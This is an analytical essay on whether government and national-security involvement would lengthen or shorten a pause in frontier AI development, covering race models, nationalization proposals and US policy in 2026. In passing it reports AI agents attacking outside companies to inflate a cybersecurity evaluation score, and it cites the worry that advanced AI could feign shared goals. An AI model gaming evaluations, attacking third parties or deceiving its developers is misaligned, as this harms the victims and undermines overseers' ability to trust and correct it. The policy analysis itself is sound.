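# National security establishments and the feasibility of pausing frontier AI

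## What limits an AI pause, and the ways governments get involved

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States. An AI pause is a deliberate halt or sharp slowing of the development of these models to gain time for safety research. A delay caused by bad management is not a pause, because nobody uses the time to make the next model safer. Proposals for a pause range from a few weeks to many years, and during 2026 the heads of some leading companies began to argue for slowing down.

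So far, AI companies have mostly decided when to train and release their models. Governments are now getting involved, including their national security establishments (the defence ministries, armed forces, intelligence agencies, and the leaders and advisers who direct them). People who favour a pause disagree about whether this helps. A government can hold back every company on its territory at once, which no company can do, but it may be less willing to stop than a company because it compares itself with a foreign rival.

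### Why some researchers want the option to stop

Researchers worry most about the period around artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across nearly all cognitive tasks. Those tasks include AI research, in which people write code, design experiments, run them on large computers and read the results. Once models can do most of that work, a company can run thousands of copies at once, and each better model is a better researcher that helps build the next. Researchers call this rapid, self-reinforcing progress an intelligence explosion. They fear it could end in superintelligence, AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field.

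(The US government uses the word differently. In September 2026 President Trump directed the executive branch to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so the White House's "Super Intelligence Force" deals with AI in general.)

Safety work does not automatically speed up as fast as AI development. Researchers have to notice how a model misbehaves, work out why, change the training, and check that the change held. If a stronger model arrives every few weeks, they are always repairing the previous one. How fast AI might improve is uncertain. The essay *A playbook for AI risk reduction focused on misaligned AI* draws on the researcher Tom Davidson's analysis for an older estimate that "mere months" could separate roughly human-level AI from something far more capable.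 In Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Leo Gao of OpenAI's technical staff compared the coming explosion to a "runaway nuclear chain reaction".

The best-known plea for slowing down came from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing extremely fast since roughly that summer and that companies should slow capability growth so risk prevention could keep up. He had also seen OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own over many steps, attack outside companies in July to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. As quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, he believes that "even an extra year or two" spent aligning models with human intentions before they reach critical levels would greatly reduce the danger. He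 would use the time for interpretability (finding out what happens inside a model), testing, and running the companies' own operations more carefully.

In a follow-up essay of 30 November, Amodei called stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants progress to slow while training continues. But a sharp slowdown serves the same purpose as a halt and faces the same limit, so it should also be called a pause.

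Others think a year or two is far too little. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) argues that getting the risk very small takes many years of slowdown. He also doubts the companies' plans to have AI systems do much of the safety research, and he wants AI research and development to stop as soon as possible. Amodei's case for slowing without stopping relies on studying the models themselves, which he calls a "gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well. On that view, time is most useful when researchers have models close to the dangerous ones to work with, and a pause of months near AGI could help a good deal. If Lifland is right, months will not be enough whoever is in charge, and only an agreement between countries can make the slowdown long enough.

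### Why a rival's distance caps a pause

A lead is the time, in months, that a rival would need to reach the leader's present capability, and it limits how long the leader can pause. If the leader stops for longer, the rival catches up, carries on, and builds the system that the leader was afraid to build, perhaps with less care. The leader has then lost its influence over how the technology arrives without gaining any safety. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports Amodei's acknowledgement that the American lead over China constrains how far democratic countries can slow.

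How long a pause can last depends on who the rival is. A company has to consider both domestic and foreign competitors, while a country only has to consider other countries. In the planning scenario in *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, American or foreign competitors overtake the leading company within 1 to 12 months. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* (2026) puts China about six to seven months behind the United States. Chinese companies might also slow down if the leader paused. They benefit from fast-following, which means keeping close behind a leader by copying its methods, learning from its models' outputs or reusing techniques it has already proven, and a paused leader would give them less to copy.

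Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, matched the time available to the political support behind it:

- With strong international cooperation, he envisages ten years for safety work and a slow, controlled transition.
- With a lead that the US government has secured, he envisages one to three years.
- A leading company on its own has two to nine months to spend, and would hand over to AI systems in a hurry.
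- With hardly any institutional support, a small team inside the company does what it can with a limited share of the computers.

These are planning assumptions that nobody has measured, but they show why some safety researchers look to governments. A lead secured by a government can provide several times as much time as a company's own lead. However, Greenblatt ranks the plans by political will, so his longer periods assume governments that already want to spend the time on safety, and a government could take control without wanting that.

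A long lead does nothing if nobody uses it, so willingness to pause, meaning how likely those in charge are to stop when they could, needs to be treated as a separate quantity. The AI2040 distillation assumes that leaders will by default be biased towards proceeding, and will accept a large chance of AI systems seizing control in order to improve their odds of winning. Competing companies have a further reason to continue. Each might prefer that all of them slow down, but a company that slows down alone loses ground, a situation Axios likened to the prisoner's dilemma.

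A government can increase the time an AI developer could pause while reducing the time it actually does. Suppose the leading American company is two months ahead of the next American company, and the United States is seven months ahead of China. An alarming test result frightens the company's managers, and they pause for the two months they can take without losing the lead. Now suppose the government had already merged the American companies into one project under the defence department. With no domestic rival left, the project could pause for seven months. But its directors won their budget by promising to stay ahead of China, and they regard each month of lead as a military advantage, so they respond to the same test result by telling the staff to keep working.

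The result would depend on who was deciding. Officials who feared an accident more than they feared China might use all seven months, while managers in a close commercial race might use none of their two months.

### From customer to owner

Governments can get involved in frontier AI, in rising order of control, by buying and using the models, testing them before release, setting security rules, compelling companies by law, or running a national project.

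When a government buys and uses a company's models, the company still decides what to build and when. The US government had become a substantial customer by late 2026. In National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, issued on 5 June, Trump told the national security agencies to make the most advanced models "broadly available to national security professionals", according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Pentagon has contracts with several AI companies and has fallen out with Anthropic over the terms. Buying models gives officials some bargaining power over a company, but also a reason to want the next model sooner.

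Testing models before release gives governments information but little control over them. Trump's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), dated 2 June, directs agencies to develop a classified way of measuring models' ability to carry out cyberattacks and to design a voluntary arrangement with developers. A company that takes part lets the government examine a qualifying model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects military networks, decides which models qualify. Under section 3(c), the order does not authorize any compulsory licence or permit for developing or releasing a model.

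Those 30 days delay a model's release, but the company can keep training its next model during them, so training pauses only if its managers choose to pause it. The Congressional Research Service points out that developers can also decline to take part in the arrangement. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and judges which models meet it, with no outside check. The government finalized the testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). The Commerce Department's AI testing centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report in América TeVé, *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan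 a la Casa Blanca*.

Security rules reach further into a company, because they govern how it guards its models and what it must report. They also bear directly on the lead. A rival that steals a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, closes the gap at once. By December 2026 Washington had moved on this front mainly by persuasion:

- The June memorandum directed defence, energy and intelligence officials to work with industry on protecting data centres.
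- On 29 September six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, a team to check them, outside auditors and a board committee to review the results. It has no formal enforcement mechanism, as the law firm Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) makes plain.
- In October the defence undersecretary Emil Michael took on the job of building a system through which companies report breaches and other incidents, according to Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.
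- On 3 December the signatories accepted dates for the accord, with auditors due by the end of the year and minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

The US government can use the law to compel companies to act. The Defense Production Act of 1950, for example, lets presidents direct private production for national defence. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 the Commerce Department instead used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own non-citizen staff. On 12 June, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer.

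The government did not publish the order, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes. Anthropic said the government was worried about a possible way around the safeguards on Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI company Anthropic suspends access to Claude Fable 5* calls the order the first known American use of export-control authority of this kind. On 30 June Anthropic announced that the department had lifted the controls, in a notice that Willison (2026) reproduced. The government had shown that it could take a leading model off the market within hours and without a new law. But by Anthropic's account, the order concerned who could use the models, and Anthropic did not report any instruction to stop training.

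The most extensive form of government involvement is a national project, a single government-directed effort to build AGI that replaces or absorbs the competing companies. A commission that advises Congress on China called for a "Manhattan Project-like" program in November 2024, but two years later the government had not started one. The Super Intelligence Force is a much smaller effort, although the director of national intelligence chairs it and Michael is a vice chair. It held its first official meeting on 15 October, with 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Stan reports that the members discussed no new laws or rules.

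### Soft nationalization

Most of the ways a government might get involved with AI companies fall between buying from them and owning them. In 2024 the AI governance researchers Cheng and Katzke used the term "soft nationalization" for growing government control of AI companies through contracts, rules and legal pressure, without ownership. They expected the US government to increase its control gradually as security worries grew, and thought a full takeover unlikely.

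American policymakers credit private competition with the country's lead in AI. A government takeover would remove the competitors, the profit motive and the variety of approaches, so officials who care about the lead would hesitate to order one. A takeover would also be difficult. Microsoft, Google and Meta were each worth more than $1 trillion, and the chip maker Nvidia about $3 trillion. Taking only their AI laboratories would be easier, but the laboratories are closely integrated with the rest of each business, and shareholders would fight. Finally, the government can usually get what it wants from a company without owning it, through milder measures that cost less.

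The argument that a takeover would be difficult is weaker for OpenAI and Anthropic, which are not divisions of a larger company. The argument from officials' beliefs depends on how frightened they are, and Cheng and Katzke allow that the right circumstances could still lead to a takeover. On the whole, the events of 2026 fit their forecast. The government used purchasing, testing, persuasion and, once, compulsion, but it nationalized nothing. Its control did not increase steadily. The export controls on Anthropic ended within three weeks, and by the autumn the White House preferred what Trump called "tremendous self-policing".

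Cheng and Katzke's list of possible government measures includes prior approval for large training runs, licences for developers and a ban on training above some threshold. They cite the American moratorium on gain-of-function research, experiments that make a pathogen more dangerous, as a precedent for a ban. A government could therefore order a pause without owning any laboratories. But they predicted that the United States would not slow frontier development without an international agreement that included China, because it sees technological dominance as a matter of national security. In their account, the government could gain much more control over AI companies and still be almost entirely unwilling to pause.

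### What to compare

Each degree of government involvement can be judged by how it changes the length and likelihood of a useful pause, compared with competition among private companies. A useful pause is one in which people with access to the most capable models spend the time on safety work. Barring foreigners from a finished model does not count unless the company also moves its researchers to safety work. A project slowed because its staff are waiting for security clearances does not count either.

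Competing companies sometimes stop, so the comparison cannot assume that they never do. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that the July attack by the company's agents forced it to pause model training. OpenAI had rivals close behind at the time.

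## The case for a government program to win the race to AGI

People who want the US government to build AGI mostly want the United States to have it before China does, and few of them are interested in slowing down. But the fullest version of their argument, which the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, allows for a pause. He thinks a country needs a large lead over its rival before it can stop to check that its systems are safe. Five months later, a congressional commission recommended racing to AGI and did not mention a pause.

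### What the Commission asked for

Congress created the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission in October 2000 to study how trade with China affects American national security. The leaders of both parties appoint its 12 members, who hold hearings, take classified briefings and write a report every year. The commission can only advise. It has no program money and no authority over any agency. In 2024 it heard 59 expert witnesses, and all 12 members voted to approve that year's report.

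In its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), the Commission asked Congress to create and pay for a "Manhattan Project-like program" whose purpose would be to race to AGI and obtain it. The Manhattan Project was the secret wartime effort that built the first atomic bombs. The report contained 32 recommendations, and the Commission put this one at the top of the ten it considered most important.

The Commission also asked for "broad multiyear contracting authority" for the executive branch, along with funding, so that the government could sign such contracts with AI, cloud and data centre companies. A company is more willing to spend billions on a data centre if it already has a customer committed for several years.

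The Commission's other specific request was for a "DX" rating, the highest priority the Pentagon can give to an order. Under the Defense Production Act, the government can make suppliers fill defence orders before commercial ones, and DX orders before all other defence orders. If a chip maker had sold its next year of production to online retailers and the AGI program then ordered 100,000 chips with a DX rating, the chip maker would have to fill the program's order first. The Commission wanted the defence secretary to give this rating to "items in the artificial intelligence ecosystem", which could cover much more than chips.

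The Commission left most of the program's design open. Michael Kuiken, the commissioner who had proposed the idea, told Axios (2025) that the Commission had left the method to the executive branch, and that the government would have to work through contracts with AI companies, as it had with industry in the Apollo program. The program could therefore be one merged laboratory or several competing companies that all receive federal money. Only a merged laboratory would have no American rivals if it wanted to pause. Federal money for competing companies would speed all of them up.

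The recommendation includes no condition for stopping. The companies would work "at a pace and scale consistent with the goal of U.S. AGI leadership", and the Commission did not explain what they should do if a model behaved dangerously. When Axios asked about humans losing control of AGI, Kuiken answered that he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government, and that there were "definitely risks along the way". He did not address whether anyone could control it. Randall Schriver, the Commission's vice chair at the time of the interview, said he was less worried about the lack of regulation than about Americans being "complacent and asleep at the switch" while China surged ahead. Someone who sees complacency as the main danger will probably be slow to approve a pause.

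### Whether China was racing

Jacob Helberg, a commissioner and a senior adviser to the chief executive of the defence software company Palantir, defended the recommendation to Reuters. He said that countries that are first to exploit a period of rapid technological change can often shift the global balance of power, and that "China is racing towards AGI".

The Commission's report supports the first of these points better than the second. Its technology chapter, *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), describes how the Chinese military might use AI to find American forces faster in a conflict over Taiwan, coordinate drones and help commanders plan. It cites a count of almost 2,000 Chinese military contracts from 2020, of which 119 appeared to be directly related to AI, mostly for things like autonomous vehicles and reconnaissance. This is evidence that China wants military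 AI, but none of those systems is AGI or an obvious step towards it.

The journalist Garrison Lovely examined the evidence for Helberg's second claim in *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race*, published the day the report came out. He found only a handful of mentions of AGI in the report's 793 pages, all in the sections that recommended racing to build it. China's 2017 national AI plan set a goal of leading the world by 2030, but the target attached to that goal was an industry worth 1 trillion yuan. Lovely found that this was only a little more than market forecasts suggested China would reach anyway. He thought the plan looked like ordinary industrial policy, since a government that expected AGI by 2030 would have expected far more growth.

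He also found mistakes that made him doubt how well the Commission understood the technology. The report mentions a product called "ChatGPT-3", which never existed, and describes OpenAI, a company, as "a closed model". The definition of AGI is a more serious problem, because it sets the program's goal. The Commission defined AGI as systems "as good as or better than human capabilities across all cognitive domains" that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task". A system that only matched humans would meet the first part of this definition but not the second, so officials could not use it to tell when the program had succeeded.

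Lovely did not claim to know that China was not racing. A plan from 2017 is weak evidence about Chinese policy in late 2024, and a secret program would not appear in public documents. But the Commission's chapter gives some reason to doubt that China was racing. It put Chinese companies at least a year behind in generative AI. Chinese regulators were making companies prepare between 20,000 and 70,000 test questions to show that their models gave politically safe answers, a burden that a government racing to AGI would probably not have imposed. Chinese officials had also met American ones in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI risks. However, the chapter also cites an estimate that China had put more than $150 billion of state-led investment into semiconductors since 2014. That investment would help China in a race to AGI even if its leaders had made it for other reasons.

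Helberg did not reply to Lovely's request for comment. The closest thing to an answer came from Kuiken in the Axios interview in February 2025, just after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model surprisingly close to the best American ones. Kuiken said that "we should assume that at any time we are going to be surprised" by China, and that the United States should not wait for its intelligence agencies to discover that it had fallen behind.

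This is a reasonable argument for preparing, since a large program takes years to set up. It is a weaker argument for racing, because it would apply whether or not China was racing. DeepSeek's model showed what Chinese engineers could do with limited resources, but it did not show that the Chinese state had decided to build AGI. If it had not, an American crash program with a wartime name might lead it to start, leaving the United States less time to pause.

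### How Aschenbrenner gets from racing to pausing

Aschenbrenner had made a much more detailed case in *The Project*, the fourth part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He mainly predicts that the US government will take charge of AGI whether or not anyone recommends it, and that the national security establishment will do so once its leaders see what the technology can do.

He starts with the military consequences of superintelligence, which he expects to produce new weapons and make the entire American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s. A lead of a few months could then decide a war. He compares leaving superintelligence to a company to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

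He then argues that an intelligence service that makes stealing a model's weights its top priority will probably succeed against any private company. To stop it, he says, researchers would have to accept extreme vetting, constant monitoring, limits on their freedom to leave their jobs, and work inside a SCIF, a secure facility for classified material. The data centres would also need physical protection. Aschenbrenner thinks that only a government can provide all of this, and that security alone is enough to justify a government project.

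*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), based on a year's work on how to set up and secure a government AGI program, says that all of the leading American laboratories are "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party already has access to them. Outsiders can't easily check this. But if it is even partly true, the American lead is shorter than the gap between public models suggests, because China could already have some of the unreleased work.

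Aschenbrenner also favors a government program because he does not want a chief executive or a nonprofit board to control the most powerful weapon in the world. Courts, elections and officers who refuse illegal orders have long restrained the American government, and he trusts them more than AI companies' own governance arrangements, which he says collapsed at their first test.

His argument about safety bears most directly on a pause. Competing companies have commercial reasons to go through an intelligence explosion without slowing down, and he expects at least some of them to neglect safety. He says the United States may want to "spend some of our lead" on solving safety problems, but the companies would have to coordinate to do it. He does not think regulation would be quick enough when the situation changes every week. He thinks a government project would have a "clear lead and breathing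 room".

The pause therefore depends on the steps before it. Merging the laboratories removes the domestic rivals. Security keeps the foreign rival from copying the work during the pause. Pooling chips and researchers lengthens the lead, and Aschenbrenner's series calls for a lead of years, not months. He thinks someone who cares about safety should want the United States to race now, because a country only a few weeks ahead when dangerous systems arrive will have no time to pause.

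In his account, the government could work with the companies as the Pentagon works with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, without necessarily taking them over. The leading laboratories would "voluntarily" merge (the quotation marks are his), a few hundred researchers would move to a secure location, and Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power. The United States would bring in Britain, Japan, South Korea and other allies. It would also offer other countries a share of the benefits if they gave up their own superintelligence projects and accepted limits on dangerous uses. This offer could eventually make a pause easier, because the United States would not have to race a rival that had agreed to stop. But the United States would have to win first, or at least look certain to win.

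### What the argument depends on

The weakest step in this argument is the assumption that racing lengthens the lead. Racing also makes dangerous systems arrive sooner, and the time lost has some value for safety too.

Suppose that the United States would reach dangerous capability in four years at its present pace, with a lead of seven months over China, and that a government program would get it there in three years with a lead of twelve months. The program would add five months to the longest pause the country could take once the dangerous models exist, but it would remove twelve months of research before that point. This would improve safety only if a month of research with the dangerous models is worth more than 2.4 months of earlier research. Amodei's view of how much researchers learn from the models themselves would favour the program, while Lifland's call for many years of slowdown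 would count against it.

The numbers are invented, but they show how much the outcome depends on China's response. If China sees the American program and speeds up by the same amount, the lead stays at seven months, and the United States has lost a year and gained nothing. If Chinese spies steal the weights, the lead is close to zero, and the United States has also lost the year.

Aschenbrenner's security measures don't have this problem. A company or government that protects its models better keeps more of its lead without bringing dangerous systems any closer. For making a pause possible, security is the strongest part of his case, and it does not require a race. He ties security to the race because he thinks only a government project could keep the secrets safe, and because he expects the government to want a project anyway. Someone could accept his account of Chinese espionage and conclude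 that the government should guard the laboratories without trying to speed them up.

The other uncertainty is whether the people in charge would use the lead to slow down once they had it. Aschenbrenner describes a situation they might face, in which some safety measurements are ambiguous, there are warning signs that the next generation of models might go wrong, and someone proposes delaying the next training run by three months. Then an intelligence report indicates that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead with its own intelligence explosion. He asks what they should do but does not answer.

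This scenario shows the pause failing at the moment it is needed. The officials have the authority to stop, and their program has no domestic rivals and is secure, at least until the theft. Whether they stop depends on how they weigh an uncertain technical warning against an alarming report about an enemy, and advisers in a national security establishment have spent their careers reading reports like the latter. Aschenbrenner himself is "not confident that a government project would be competent" in such a crisis. He calls the project inevitable without claiming that it will be good, and argues that private companies would do worse.

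People who take a government project seriously can try to build safeguards into it from the start. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) considers a scenario in which the US government has put AGI development under its direct control, and proposes four priorities and seven safety features for reducing the risks. The Commission's recommendation had no such list. If Congress had enacted it as written, the companies would have had long contracts and priority access to chips, and whoever ran the program would later have had to add any power to stop it.

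### What happened to the recommendation

Congress did not create the program. When Axios spoke to the commissioners in February 2025, they were still presenting the report to lawmakers and officials, and Congress was busy with its budget bill. At the end of that year, Congress took the much smaller step of telling the Pentagon, in the annual defence authorization act, to set up a steering committee to study advanced AI, including AGI, and prepare a policy for it. In its November 2025 report, the Commission recommended another race, this time in quantum technology, and asked Congress for a "Quantum First" national goal with a target date of 2030.

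The same month, on 24 November 2025, Trump signed an executive order that sounded more like the original proposal. It launched the Genesis Mission and put the Department of Energy in charge. The order describes the mission as "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project", a natural comparison because the department's national laboratories grew out of the wartime project.

The order directs the department to build a computing platform that connects its supercomputers and laboratories with the government's large scientific datasets. Researchers would use the platform to train AI models for particular sciences and to build AI agents that test hypotheses and automate parts of experiments. The order also directs the energy secretary to identify at least 20 challenges in fields such as nuclear fusion, biotechnology, critical materials and semiconductors, and to demonstrate the platform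 on at least one within 270 days. In December 2025 the department announced agreements with 24 organizations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

The Genesis Mission is not the program the Commission asked for. It aims to use AI to speed up science, not to build AGI before China does. It did not merge the companies or take over their training runs, and they kept competing while working with the department. An executive order cannot appropriate money, so the mission could not supply the long-term funding central to the Commission's request. The order also did not give the industry a DX rating.

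It is not the project that Aschenbrenner predicted either, though his date of 2027 or 2028 has not yet passed. He expected officials to act after the "first genuinely terrifying demonstrations of AI", such as an AI system hacking critical systems by itself. The July 2026 attack by OpenAI's agents came close to that, but the laboratories were still separate in December.

The Genesis Mission gives the government some of what a national project would need, including secure computing sites, staff with security clearances, and working agreements with the leading companies. A later president could build on these. But the mission has so far done nothing to lengthen a pause, because the companies still hold their own model weights and compete with one another.

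## The case that a state project would race harder than companies

A single government project could have a longer lead than any company has today and still never pause. Opponents of a national project who make this argument think it would change what its leaders want as well as what they can do. They say officials would fear losing to China more than managers fear losing to a competitor, and that a project meant to win would be politically hard to stop. They also say that China would probably start its own project, that secrecy would shut out critics, and that nobody outside the government could tell the project to slow down. The published arguments support some of these claims much better than others, but none of the claims rests on direct evidence, because no country is known to have run such a project.

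### Losing to a country and losing to a company

A company that loses the race to AGI loses money and might go out of business, but its managers would still live in the same country under the same laws. Officials who expect to lose the race to a hostile country may think their own country's independence is at risk.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, give an example of how such officials might reason. Suppose the United States is about to build superintelligence, and its officials see a 10% chance of losing control of it and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. Officials who regard a Chinese victory as just as bad as losing control would rationally go ahead, because that is the smaller risk, even though losing control would threaten everyone.

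Similar reasoning can lead officials to reject a short pause. Suppose, using invented numbers, that waiting three months would cut the chance of losing control from 10% to 7% but give China a 4% chance of finishing first. If officials think the two outcomes are equally bad, the pause raises the total danger from 10% to almost 11%, so they reject it. If they think a Chinese victory is only half as bad as losing control, the weighted total falls to a little under 9%, and they accept the pause.

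Katzke and Futerman assume that governments think this way without trying to prove it. They take the assumption from people who want to race, in order to show where it leads. The comparison with companies is mostly an inference, though one participant in an online exchange, *Should we nationalize AI development*, makes it directly, warning that racing between nations could be more hostile than racing between companies, "perhaps even to the point of violence". But some company heads already talk like defence officials, which makes the contrast less clear. Amodei wrote in 2024 that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

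### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model that shows how much this hostility matters. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can go faster by taking fewer precautions. The model works like this:

- There are n teams. Each has a capability, which chance sets somewhere between 0 and a maximum called µ.
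- Each team chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its "enmity" towards the rival.

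Enmity runs from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The officials in Katzke and Futerman's example see China's success that way.

Suppose none of the n teams knows how capable any team is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety level s by a tiny amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning in place of a rival is worth s × e to it. But the team would have won anyway one time in n, and in those cases the cut only makes a disaster more likely. Teams stop cutting when these two effects balance, at s = µ/(e × n), which leaves a 1 − µ/(e × n) chance of disaster. If µ is at least e × n, every team takes full precautions.

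The danger therefore depends on enmity multiplied by the number of teams. If µ is 1 and five companies compete with an enmity of 0.3, e × n is 1.5 and the chance of disaster is 33%. If two national projects with an enmity of 0.9 replace them, e × n is 1.8 and the chance rises to 44%, even though there are fewer competitors. The two projects would be safer than the five companies if their enmity were below 0.75.

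Armstrong and colleagues also worked out what happens when teams know more. Their formulas give these chances of disaster for the same example:

| What the teams know about capability | Five teams, enmity 0.3 | Two teams, enmity 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 33% | 44% |
| Only their own | 62% | 65% |
| Everyone's | 51% | 63% |

The two hostile projects are more dangerous in every row, but the result depends on the companies having low enmity. If the five companies had an enmity above 0.4, two projects could not be more dangerous than them in the first row, because the model doesn't allow an enmity above 1. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge and building trust between nations.

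The model also contains a formula for something close to a pause. When everyone's capability is known, the highest safety level the leader can maintain equals its lead divided by the second team's enmity. If the leader is more careful than that, the second team will gain by cutting its own precautions and overtaking. A leader that is 0.2 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 0.4 can set its safety at 0.5. If a national project increased the lead to 0.3 but also raised the rival's enmity to 0.75, the leader's safety would have to fall to 0.4. An American project that openly aimed at superiority over China could therefore have a longer lead but less room to be careful.

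These numbers are illustrative, not estimates of real risks. The model assumes that every team feels the same enmity towards every other, but American companies already compete with Chinese companies, which they would particularly hate to lose to. Some of the hostility in the two-project case would therefore exist without a merger. The critics' argument holds only if the merger itself makes the two countries more hostile to each other.

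### Stopping a project that exists to win

The claim that a national project would be politically hard to stop comes mainly from Hadshar and Davidson's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (Forethought, 2024, updated March 2025). They accept Aschenbrenner's point that merging the companies' chips could lengthen the American lead and leave more time to pause later.

But if the merger was partly meant to reach AGI before China, they think it might become harder for the United States to slow down "at the crucial time", even with the longer lead. By this they mean the period between human-level AI and superintelligence, when AI first threatens human survival and safety work is particularly valuable.

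They support the claim that a state project would race harder than companies with one short explanation, that there would be a stronger story about racing to beat China, and they offer no historical evidence. The claim is still plausible, because a director who had won the budget by promising to beat China would have to explain to Congress why the project had stopped. A chief executive also answers to investors, but a disaster could destroy their returns, so the company can present a pause as a way of protecting their money.

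If this is right, how officials justify the project at the start will affect how easily they can defend a pause later. Those who had presented it to Congress as a way to prevent accidents could defend a pause as part of the plan. The Commission's 2024 proposal for "racing to" AGI is the kind of project that Hadshar and Davidson worry about.

Clear technical evidence of danger might change officials' minds, but they might never get it. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) points out that advanced AI systems could convincingly pretend to share their developers' goals, so a project could build a dangerous system without knowing it. Noticing and solving problems takes time, and Barnett and Scher expect a racing project to solve only the easiest ones. Both work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants an international halt to frontier AI development,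 and they think the race is extremely dangerous whoever runs it.

### China's answer and the Manhattan Trap

The point critics of a state project most agree on is that a rival would respond to it. Barnett and Scher expect other countries to see an American project as a Manhattan Project for AI, which could push China to race or to threaten sabotage. They think private development is less alarming, because the government doesn't openly signal that it intends to overpower China. Hadshar and Davidson add that China might centralize its own AI development, and if it did so more efficiently than the United States, the American lead could shrink. China might also try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips.

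Katzke and Futerman use this to argue that racing to superintelligence is self-defeating. They say the case for racing assumes that superintelligence would give whoever builds it first a decisive military advantage, including over countries with nuclear weapons. It also assumes that governments are rational, put their own survival first, and understand what superintelligence could do. Katzke and Futerman accept both assumptions for the sake of argument and derive three dangers from them.

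The first danger is war. If superintelligence would leave China defenceless, a rational Chinese government would have reason to attack American data centres before the project finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons. China might not attack if it didn't understand the stakes, but then it would not be racing either. The United States could try to hide the project, but the size of the data centres would make that difficult. China might also hold back if it expected to win, but then the race would have to be close, and the United States would have no lead to use for safety work.

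This creates a problem for Aschenbrenner's plan to protect the project with extreme security. If Chinese spies can still steal the work, China keeps up, and if they can't, China has a stronger reason to attack.

The second danger is losing control. One country could gain a decisive advantage before others catch up only if AI improved extremely quickly, which would leave the least time to develop ways of controlling it. The third danger is that the few people who controlled a superintelligence would also have a decisive advantage over everyone else in their own country, so an American project meant to defend democracy could end democracy in the United States.

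Katzke and Futerman conclude that the two countries are in a "trust dilemma", in which each would rather hold back as long as the other does. In their example, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. With these numbers, a country should hold back if it thinks there is more than about an 11% chance that its rival will do the same.

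The argument depends mostly on the value of 2 assigned to winning alone. If that value were 9, a country would hold back only if it thought its rival was more likely than not to do the same. At 10 or more, it would race whatever it expected its rival to do. Katzke and Futerman have reasons for a low value, since the winner still risks war, loss of control and the end of democracy. But people would be unlikely to set up a national project to win alone unless they valued winning much more highly.

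Katzke and Futerman's argument also applies only to a race for superintelligence. Someone can want a government project to protect model weights, or to keep a general technological advantage, without assuming that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the world. Katzke and Futerman agree that seeking a general advantage need not involve such a race.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung reach a similar conclusion in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026), relying less heavily on the two assumptions. They warn that the United States could lose the race, provoke a war, or lose control of the AI. They are less sure about an early attack, because political leaders without concrete evidence of superintelligence may dismiss it as science fiction, and neither country would lightly attack a nuclear power. But they think the risk of an attack would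 rise if one country could see that the other's AI was going through an intelligence explosion.

Like Lovely, they doubt that China is racing. They point out that neither country has imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They also note that the US government has allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which a government determined to win at any cost would probably not do.

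### Secrecy

The critics have a stronger case on secrecy, because Aschenbrenner and other supporters of a national project want it too. Rendall and colleagues think that racing encourages secrecy and makes a proper public debate about the risks harder. Katzke and Futerman argue that a project in a race would have to work quickly, in secret and without public input. Merging the companies into one project would also remove the people best placed to spot a problem, because, as Hadshar and Davidson point out, competing companies have both the technical expertise and the incentive to expose each other's malpractice.

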